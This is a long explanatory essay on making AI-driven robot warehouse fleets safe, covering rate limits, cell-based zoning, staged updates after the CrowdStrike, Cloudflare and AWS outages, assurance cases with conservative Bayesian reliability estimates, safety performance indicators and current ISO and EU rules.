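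Spare staff capacity works like a buffer of goods. By the queueing formula, reducing a supervisor's load from 95 percent to 80 cuts the average wait from 19 service times to 4, but the company pays for more idle time. Adding capacity can also cause failures. In November 2020, a small addition of capacity triggered an outage of Kinesis, a data-streaming service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020).

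### Limits on requests

A rate limit restricts how many requests a system accepts at once. This interrupts the feedback loop in which overload creates more work, which increases the overload.

Suppose a warehouse network recovers from an outage and all 40 robots request a job from the fleet manager at once. Each request takes one second to process, and a robot that has waited 20 seconds cancels its request and sends another. After 20 seconds, 20 robots have jobs and the other 20 have sent new requests. If the fleet manager does not discard cancelled requests, it spends the next 20 seconds processing them, and by then the new ones have expired too. This repeats, so half the fleet never gets a job. If only ten robots can have a request pending at a time, all 40 have jobs within 40 seconds.

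AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes a collapse of this kind in October 2025. After a database outage, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had to reconnect to a large number of them. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers began restricting incoming work and restarting parts of the system at 4.14 am, and by 5.28 am the software had reconnected to every server. However, restricting incoming work meant rejecting many customers' requests to start new virtual servers.

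### Forty robots in four zones

Cloud companies also divide their services into cells, each a complete copy of the service that handles its own share of the customers. Cells limit the spread of failures, as watertight compartments limit flooding in a ship. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) explains that with ten cells, the failure of one leaves 90 percent of requests unaffected. The drawbacks include duplicated infrastructure, special tools and a router that directs each request to the right cell. Because every cell depends on the router, AWS advises designers to keep it as simple as possible.

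In the warehouse, the company could divide the 40 robots run by one fleet manager into four zones of ten, each with its own fleet manager, wireless network and power supply. In this illustration, robots stop when they lose their network link.

Suppose first that a network switch fails. In the undivided warehouse, all 40 robots lose their connection and stop. In the divided one, ten stop and the other 30 keep working, provided their routes do not cross the stopped zone.

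Now suppose the company installs a new perception model on every robot overnight, and the model mistakes wet floors for obstacles. When cleaners wash the floors in the morning, all 40 robots stop in both layouts. The zone boundaries cannot contain the mistake because the robots in every zone run the new model. If the company had updated one zone first and waited, only ten robots would have stopped, and staff could have restored the old model.

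| Event | One zone of 40 | Four zones, updated together | Four zones, updated one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost network link | 40 robots stop | 10 stop | 10 stop |
| Faulty model update | 40 robots stop | 40 stop | 10 stop |

Zones make a fleet less flexible, because idle robots in one zone cannot help in another. Suppose the warehouse needs an average of 32 robots at once, and the number follows a Poisson distribution. A shared fleet of 40 is too small about 7 percent of the time. A zone that has ten robots and needs eight on average is short about 18 percent of the time.

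Zones also don't automatically reduce total downtime. If one fleet manager runs all 40 robots and fails for an hour each year, the company loses 40 robot-hours a year. If four fleet managers run 10 robots each and fail as often, the company still loses 40. AWS argues that cells reduce total downtime because engineers can test and repair small units more easily, but it gives no measurements. The more certain benefit is that a failure rarely stops the whole warehouse.

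### Staged release after the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all computers running its Falcon software. Millions of Windows machines crashed, and many needed repair by hand, according to heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* (2025).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a rule in the update that checked a 21st input value when the software on each computer supplied only 20. The software tried to read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The update contained rules for detecting attacks, not an AI model. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software had never needed to look it up. A separate checking program approved the update because it was also written for 21 values.

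CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the software check the length of the list. It also began to release such updates in stages. It starts with a small group, waits for data before each expansion, and can roll the update back. The faulty rule crashed computers soon after it arrived, so releasing it to a small group first would very probably have revealed the problem.

The internet services company Cloudflare had a similar outage that did involve AI. On 18 November 2025, an automatic update to its machine-learning classifier for identifying bots reached data centres in hundreds of cities almost instantly, and Cloudflare's network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. At the time, Cloudflare released new software in stages but sent configuration changes, including updates like this one, everywhere at once. It now stages configuration changes too, and its systems keep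 the last working configuration if they cannot read a new one.

Staging works less well for faults that rarely appear. Suppose a new perception model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 robot-hours. Ten robots working around the clock have about a 21 percent chance of making it at least once in a day, and an 81 percent chance in a week. Even when the mistake occurs, someone has to notice it, and a failure to detect a person may leave no trace in the logs if nobody is hurt.

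Releasing an update slowly is also a problem when the update fixes something dangerous. Cloudflare's next big outage, on 5 December 2025, began with a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, and a slow release would have left some of them exposed for longer. A warehouse that updates its robots in stages could run those with the old model more slowly until they are updated.

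Rolling back also takes preparation. If engineers have retrained the planner to match a new perception component, restoring only the old perception component would recreate the kind of mismatch that made a robot misjudge distances. Staff should restore versions that engineers have tested together, and they need a way to restore them on a robot that cannot start. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes software that now detects repeated crashes and automatically switches the computer to a safe mode.

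A company can also keep different versions in service permanently. CrowdStrike lets customers keep chosen computers on a particular version of its detection rules, and Cloudflare runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. In a warehouse that mixed versions, a mistake introduced by the newest one would never reach the whole fleet of robots. But engineers would have to test how robots running different versions work together, and mixing versions doesn't protect against an older mistake that they all contain.

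### Working without the network and slowing down

Bulusu points out that remote services and updates allow network congestion or an unexpected software interaction to spread into the physical world. Designers can weaken this link by letting machines continue with the last instructions they received, which AWS calls static stability. In AWS's October 2025 outage, virtual servers that were already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones for hours.

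A machine gets this benefit only if it doesn't wait for the missing service. During an earlier AWS outage, in July 2024, some customers' programs froze because they were set to pause until they could store their logs. Programs set to carry on ran normally but could lose records. A robot should likewise keep moving when it can't upload its logs, and store them on board for investigators.

A robot that loses its link could slow to 0.5 metres per second, drive to the nearest parking bay and leave the aisle clear. This graded response keeps one stopped robot from setting off a chain of blockages. In the full aisle described earlier, halving the speed from 2 metres per second reduces traffic by only about a fifth, because slower robots can follow each other more closely.

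A robot that keeps operating locally after its network link fails is using an old map and cannot receive a remote stop command. If the company's safety argument depends on that command, the robot has to stop as soon as the link fails. Local operation is suitable only where the robot's own stop function and buttons within reach of staff provide enough protection. Slowing down is the wrong response to a broken brake or a blinded scanner because the robot keeps moving.

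### Simplifying the task

Designers can sometimes remove the need for AI perception. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which has to recognise cars and pedestrians if it shares its route with them. On a dedicated, isolated track, the bus does not need a sophisticated AI perception system, and engineers can assure its guards by conventional means.

A warehouse could fence off a corridor between the storage area and the dock. Robots there would follow floor markers, and opening a gate would cut their power. Engineers would then have to show that the fence, gates and markers work, which is far easier than showing that a neural network detects every crouching worker.

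The corridor takes up floor space, forces pickers to walk around it and is hard to move when the layout changes. Maintenance staff still have to enter it. A single track also simplifies the interactions but tightens the coupling, since one broken robot blocks everything behind it. A passing bay or a second track would restore some slack but take up more space.

### Central control and local discretion

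As Perrow argued, tight coupling calls for central control, while complexity calls for local discretion.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Central control | Central control and local discretion, which conflict |
| Loose coupling | Either | Local discretion |

The conflict arises in the top right corner, where a crowded robot warehouse may end up.

Designers of automated fleets have mostly divided decisions by how quickly they must be made. In Negri's design, the human supervisor sets missions and limits, while each robot decides within a fraction of a second whether to stop. AWS makes a similar division. A central "control plane" creates cells and moves customers between them, and a "data plane" handles requests and keeps working if the control plane fails.

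After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo moved the line between central and local control by letting its cars cross dark traffic signals more decisively. In Ocado's more centralised warehouses, one system directs all the robots on a grid, but the clearance rule limits the damage a bad plan can cause.

This division handles fast events better than unforeseen ones, because a robot's discretion covers only the situations its designers prepared it for. Perrow wanted local discretion for situations nobody had foreseen, so the people on the floor still need authority of their own. One reasonable rule is that any picker may stop a zone, but only a supervisor who has checked the zone may restart it.

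Staff also need tools that work when the central system fails. Cloudflare secured its internal systems with its own products, so a network-wide outage could lock out the engineers trying to fix the network. Only a handful of people had emergency access. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and in April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 staff. Warehouse supervisors would be locked out in the same way if they could release a stuck robot only by logging in through the failed fleet manager.

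### How well these measures work

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes a failure in a system divided into zones, which AWS calls cells. On 30 July 2024, one Kinesis cell became overloaded, and the disruption lasted almost seven hours. The boundaries kept the other cells running normally, but they did not protect services that depended on the failed one. At least seven of AWS's own services had errors or delays, including the one that stores customers' logs. In the warehouse, a stopped zone would similarly hold up the others if it contained the only route to the dock.

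Evidence for staged release is weaker. CrowdStrike's account of its first year with the new system does not give the number of faulty updates the system caught. Cloudflare says that its changes would have avoided both of its 2025 outages, which is plausible but the company's own projection. The programme also caused an outage in February 2026, which Cloudflare traced to an attempt to automate a risky manual procedure for removing customers' internet addresses.

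None of these cases involves robots. A cloud service can often move work from one computer to another, but a robot stopped in an aisle stays there until someone moves it. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured stoppages or injuries in robot fleets, including storage grids like Ocado's, before and after a company introduced zones or staged updates. The experiments by Paliskara and colleagues suggest a possible drawback. Separate AI agents used shared resources less well than a single agent, and four fleet managers competing for the same chargers might too.

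A company could test its own zones cheaply by disconnecting one on a quiet night and counting how many robots stop in the other three. Measuring any effect on injuries would take far longer because injuries are rare.

### Detecting fleet-wide patterns during operation

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the whole system that no part shows by itself, such as a traffic jam that keeps re-forming in a fleet of robots even though each one drives correctly. A guard on one robot cannot detect it, so engineers have to monitor the whole fleet.

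One tool is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety argument still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a claim that a self-driving car stays at least 1 metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety argument may be wrong. The indicator can reveal either problem before there is a collision.

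For chains of stopped robots, the natural indicator is r, the average number of further stops that each stop directly causes. Estimating r well takes many stops. If 100 stops directly cause 90 others, the estimate is 0.9, but the true value could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 1.1. Chains would be short at 0.7, but at 1.1 a chain could stop the entire fleet. By the time engineers have collected enough data, the traffic may have changed.

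Engineers can also compare the fleet with a digital twin, a computer model updated with live data. A growing difference between the two could reveal an interaction that nobody listed, although its designers' blind spots might carry over into the model. The method is also immature. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 10 percent of studies demonstrated feedback from the model to the physical system. It adds that researchers usually evaluate the parts of a twin separately, even though errors can spread between connected parts.

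Monitoring can cause emergent behaviour, as it did in the Kinesis outage. Some computers in the cell had an unusually large number of small tasks, which made their status reports very long. These long reports delayed those from other computers, so the monitoring software classified healthy computers as failed and moved their work elsewhere. Moving so much work overloaded another component, and the cell began to fail.

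During the October 2025 outage, automatic health checks similarly removed working equipment from service by mistake. Engineers switched off this automatic response to restore capacity, and AWS then planned to limit how much capacity the checks could remove. A warehouse could set a similar limit, for instance by requiring a supervisor's approval before the fleet manager takes more than four of its 40 robots out of service within a minute. Each robot would still need to be able to stop itself, because a real fault could affect all 40 at once.

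## Arguing that the whole system is safe enough

Guards, zones and staged updates each reduce some risk, but someone still has to decide whether the warehouse is safe enough to open. Engineers support that decision with an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system meets a stated safety claim.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "the safety scanner fails on no more than one demand in a hundred". Evidence is a test result, measurement, inspection or proof that bears on a claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough, and why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the result as a hierarchy with one significant claim at the top.

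A case for one zone of the warehouse could look like this. The figures are illustrative and continue the earlier layer-of-protection calculation.

| Claim | Main evidence | Can tests of one component support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: robots hit people no more than once in 200 years | All the claims below | No |
| Traffic: people step into a robot's path no more than 10 times a year | Counts of people and robots, inspection of walkways | No |
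| Planner: steers around at least 9 in 10 of these people | Trials with dummies | Yes |
| Scanner: fails on no more than 1 demand in 100 | Trials with dummies | Yes |
| Bumper: fails on no more than 1 demand in 10 | Contact tests at the permitted speed | Yes |
| Independence: the planner misses no more than half of the people the scanner misses, and bumper failures are unrelated to both | Tests of each layer on the other's misses, a search for shared causes | No |
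| Interactions: robots stop in time in a full zone when every part meets its specification | Hazard analysis, tests of the whole fleet with added delays | No |

Two warehouses could have identical test reports for all three layers, yet one could have ten times the accident rate of the other because its planner and scanner have the same blind spots. The reports also would not show that small delays, each permitted on its own, could add up to a late stop.

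The interaction claim is the hardest to support because analysts cannot tell when they have found every interaction. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) call this doubt assurance uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid. They distinguish it from technical uncertainty, which concerns how well the parts perform. Another thousand trials of the scanner would reduce the technical uncertainty but not the doubt about interactions.

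Small doubts also add up. If an assessor is 95 percent sure of each of the six supporting claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. They recommend that reviewers challenge the case with counterarguments. In the warehouse, a reviewer might ask what happens when someone lies on the floor to repair a rack.

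Each layer's claim needs its own argument. For the stop function, engineers show that the requirements deal with the hazards, that the specification meets the requirements and that the software meets the specification. For a perception network, nobody can complete the last step, so engineers rely on trials and the quality of the training data to support the claim.

McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult in practice for a supplier to offer a ready-made safety case for its component. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only or to an axle. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual car. A perception component sold to many warehouses would pose the same problem.

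### From confidence to a prediction

Even a good argument leaves some chance that the system contains a fault. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that chance with a period of testing to predict how the system will perform. It is conservative because the assessor assumes the least favourable failure rate for a faulty system instead of guessing the rate.

Let C be the assessor's confidence that the system has no faults, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would get through the tests without failing. If the system passes, the chance that it also gets through m times as many hours of service is:

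(C + (1 − C) × xᵐ⁺¹) / (C + (1 − C) × x)

The lower line is the chance of passing the tests, and the upper line is the chance of passing the tests and then working throughout the service period. The assessor does not know x, so they try every value from 0 to 1 and keep the lowest result. With C at 0.95 and m at 10, the lowest result is about 96.4 percent, which occurs when x is about 0.78. Faults that cause frequent failures would probably have shown up in the tests, and faults that cause very rare failures would probably not cause one in the service period either, so the worst case lies between them.

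This is the calculation behind the earlier rule that n failure-free hours support about 10n more. The table compares it with the case where the tester has no prior knowledge.

| Further hours, compared with test hours | Chance of a failure, no prior knowledge | Chance of a failure, 95 percent confidence in no faults |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 50% | At most 1.3% |
| 10 times as many | 91% | At most 3.6% |
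| 100 times as many | 99% | At most 4.7% |
| No limit | 100% | At most 5% |

Ten is therefore a convenient multiple rather than a sharp limit. Most of the confidence comes from the engineers' argument, since the tests only reduce the worst-case chance of failure over ten times the test hours from 5 to 3.6 percent. If the assessor should have been 60 percent confident instead of 95, that worst case would be about 31 percent.

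Like the earlier bound for a channel that may contain no faults, this method suits the stop function but not the perception component.

Bloomfield and Rushby also require engineers to choose tests at random from the conditions of real use, reproduce those conditions accurately and determine reliably whether each test succeeded. A team that always rolled the same dummy across the same aisle would not cover the required variety of conditions, however many hours it tested.

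### Gaining confidence in service

The table shows that predictions are strongest over periods that are short compared with past experience. Bootstrapping therefore begins with approval for a small deployment, whose failure-free hours are then used to justify a larger one. The next table starts with 10,000 hours of tests and multiplies by ten at each stage.

| Stage | Failure-free hours so far | Further hours approved | Robots that would take a year to work them |
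|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 11 |
| 2 | 110,000 | 1.1 million | 126 |
| 3 | 1.21 million | 12.1 million | About 1,400 |
| 4 | 13.3 million | 133 million | About 15,000 |
| 5 | 146 million | 1.46 billion | About 167,000 |

Five stages would take the fleet past a billion hours, which no test programme could reach. The worst-case risk is 3.6 percent at each stage, but the total risk across all five is at most 5 percent, because the assessor's initial doubt was 5 percent.

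Philip Koopman, the self-driving car expert, criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when it starts from justified confidence in the design, but points out that early users bear more risk. In the table, stage 1 has a 3.6 percent chance of failure over 100,000 hours and stage 5 has the same chance over 1.46 billion, so the worst-case risk per hour is almost 15,000 times higher for the pickers in the first warehouse.

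Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethically sound because the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage. They compare it with a British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. The company first shows that the risk is tolerable, then lowers the estimate further as it gains experience.

The reply is convincing only if the company sets the right limit. A small fleet can easily meet a limit on the total number of failures expected in its first year, even if each robot is fairly dangerous. A limit on the yearly risk to each picker would protect staff at every warehouse, including the first to use the robots.

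Bootstrapping also assumes that no failures occur. A single failure proves that the system has a fault, so confidence that it has none falls to zero and the calculation loses its basis. Aviation can continue after a failure because no single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophe and regulators order airlines to correct the faults that incidents reveal. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults considerably improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect.

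### Retraining and growth

All these predictions depend on the future resembling the past. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it might not, because of software updates, changes in the environment, new security threats or data gradually building up inside a system. For example, tests that restart a robot every night would never reveal that its memory fills up after three weeks.

A zone of 40 robots collects about 29,000 operating hours a month. If the company retrains the perception component every month, each version leaves service just as its record becomes useful, and the next one starts with no record of its own.

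Retraining one component also weakens the evidence for the others. For example, a new planner can lower a guard's coverage. The evidence for the stop function is less affected. If engineers were 95 percent confident that it had no faults, they can stay that confident after the planner changes, because a faultless stop function works on any mix of demands. But they can no longer use its past hours of operation to judge how often it would fail if it did have faults, so the worst case rises from 3.6 percent back towards 5 percent.

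Doubling the number of robots in a zone from 20 to 40 roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could get in each other's way, from 190 to 780. Operating hours from the smaller fleet therefore include little of the crowding in the larger one. If the operator instead opens a second zone with the same layout and number of robots, most of the old hours still apply. They don't cover dependencies that the zones share, such as a fleet manager that now has twice as much work.

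### Early warnings that the argument is failing

A company can look for such changes with safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to test claims in the safety argument. Leading indicators, such as near misses, give warning before harm occurs, while lagging indicators, such as injuries, show how well the system has performed.

Injuries are too rare to be much use as a warning. If robots hit people once in 20 years instead of once in 200, the company would still wait 20 years, on average, for the first accident. False claims lower in the hierarchy can be much easier to detect. In the illustrative case, the planner should work well enough that the scanner has to make only about one emergency stop for a person a year. At that rate, three such stops in one month would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 months, so the company would have good reason to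 check the planner and the traffic before anybody was hurt.

| Claim | Possible leading indicator |
|---|---|
| Traffic | People stepping into a robot's path, counted by a ceiling camera |
| Planner | Emergency stops by the scanner for people |
| Independence | People whom the ceiling camera detects but both the planner and the scanner miss |
| Interactions | Share of stop commands that take longer than 100 milliseconds in a full zone |

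The data should not come from the robot's own perception component, which would record no violation when it missed someone. A ceiling camera is a better source as long as it does not miss the same people.

An indicator also tests only a claim that somebody wrote down. If nobody considered people lying on the floor, nobody will have set a threshold for them. Bloomfield and Rushby see no conflict between using indicators and demanding an indefeasible case, because the indicators test lesser claims. A violation that casts doubt on the top claim shows that the case was deficient.

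### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Engineers disagree about how much an assurance case should depend on the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast "safe AI", which makes the component itself trustworthy, with "safe use of AI", which makes the surrounding system safe even if the component is not. They favour the second, and want governments to encourage or require external monitoring, diversity, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk applications. They call aligning opaque models an intractable problem, and elsewhere compare adjusting an AI model to reduce the risks it creates with a fox guarding the henhouse.

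Researchers at the University of York have developed safety methods for both the learned component and the whole system. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes one called AMLAS, which engineers use to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. They define what the component is for, set requirements for its performance and robustness, and check that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the warehouse, checking the data could reveal that the training images contained too few workers in yellow vests.

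A companion method, SACE, covers the whole system in its operating context, including what it does outside its intended conditions. Two further analyses connect the methods. The first covers how the system's picture of the world could become wrong, as when perception misses a picker. The second identifies decisions that would be unsafe even with a perfect picture, such as taking a blind corner too fast. York's approach combines safe AI with systems engineering, so it is unfair to describe it as trust in the component alone.

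The argument for the whole system's safety is weakest in its evidence about the AI component. Bloomfield and Rushby note that training sets are so large that developers often use another AI system to label them. Researchers have proved that some small networks are robust, meaning that slight changes to an image do not change their answer. As of June 2025, they had not done this for a self-driving car's object detector, and a robust network can still be consistently wrong. This evidence can support a modest claim, such as that a planner avoids nine people in ten, but not a claim of only one failure in a billion hours.

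Supporters of guaranteed safe AI propose to write a formal safety specification, build a mathematical model of the world and use a verifier to prove that the AI meets the specification in that model. A successful proof would cover every situation in the model, which no amount of testing could do. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the approach addresses only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system. They say it leaves out hazard analysis, checking that the requirements deal with the hazards, and the overall assurance case, although they accept that supporters may take these for granted.

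The objection matters in practice because a proof, like a simulation, cannot reveal a hazard that its model leaves out, such as a picker hidden behind a passing robot.

Burton and McDermid accept machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context, but argue that technical measures alone cannot make a complex system acceptably safe. Managers and regulators also have to control risk, and everyone has to keep checking after deployment. They point out that the car standard ISO 26262 deals mainly with component faults. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers cars that are unsafe even though nothing has broken, but gives no guidance on how many unknown dangerous situations are acceptable. Because some will always remain, they want engineers to design systems that can withstand surprises. This position fits the San Francisco power cut well, since the cars followed their design and the company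 ran short of operators.

In the illustrative case, if the planner were the only layer, it could miss no more than one person in 2,000, and supporting that with 95 percent confidence would take about 6,000 trials without a miss. With the scanner and bumper behind it, missing one person in ten could be acceptable, and about 30 trials without a miss would support that with the same confidence. As Bloomfield and Rushby argue, architecture makes the claim about the AI much easier to support, but the company must still justify the weaker claim, and York's methods help with that. The company must also support the independence claim, which may take more work than the trials it avoided.

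### What current rules require

Standards and laws cover individual safety functions more fully than independence or interactions. The closest fit for the warehouse is ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks. It sets performance levels (reliability ratings) for functions such as detecting people and braking, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Updated Edition of ISO 3691-4 Published* (2023). The current edition (ISO, 2023) also specifies how to prepare the operating zone, because the zone's condition strongly affects safety. A draft revision (ISO, 2026) was open for comment until 9 September 2026. A high rating supports the claim about the scanner but does not show that the planner detects people the scanner misses.

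ISO and IEC are also preparing ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI and functional safety. Its first part will set requirements for processes and architectures, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. It covers both AI inside a safety function and safety functions without AI that protect people from an AI system, so it allows for both sides of the dispute. The series was still in draft in spring 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on Part 3, and no final version appears to be available yet. For now, engineers can use ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report with guidance on the same subject.

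UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, is the most relevant to monitoring. Bloomfield and Rushby call its requirements for safety performance indicators extensive. McDermid and colleagues note that such standards generally set goals and describe methods only broadly, so two companies could meet them with evidence of very different strength.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to RISE's *Webinar*, so the directive still governs robots sold in December 2026. Both laws require that a fault in a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, a rule similar to the single-failure criterion. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* reports that under the new regulation, machines must also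 identify the software they need to run safely and record every change to it. Those records would help a company work out which of its past hours still count after an update.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. This gives robot makers a reason to keep AI out of their guards, since a conventional laser scanner is not in that category. The wording clearly covers a guard that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose network is fixed after training.

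Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interactions with people or other systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* adds that robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", such as backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy is therefore optional, and the article does not require a backup to be independent of the system it protects. Developers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. A fleet manager that learned from the congestion its own decisions caused would be one example.

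However, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act so that only a few of its provisions cover AI in machines. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

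The amendment also clarifies that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it is used solely to optimise performance. If each robot can stop safely whatever command the fleet manager sends, the company could argue that the fleet manager only optimises traffic. That argument fails if the robots rely on the fleet manager to avoid collisions. Whether or not the fleet manager counts as a safety component, new robots could be on sale under the Machinery Regulation for up to 18 months before its AI requirements apply.
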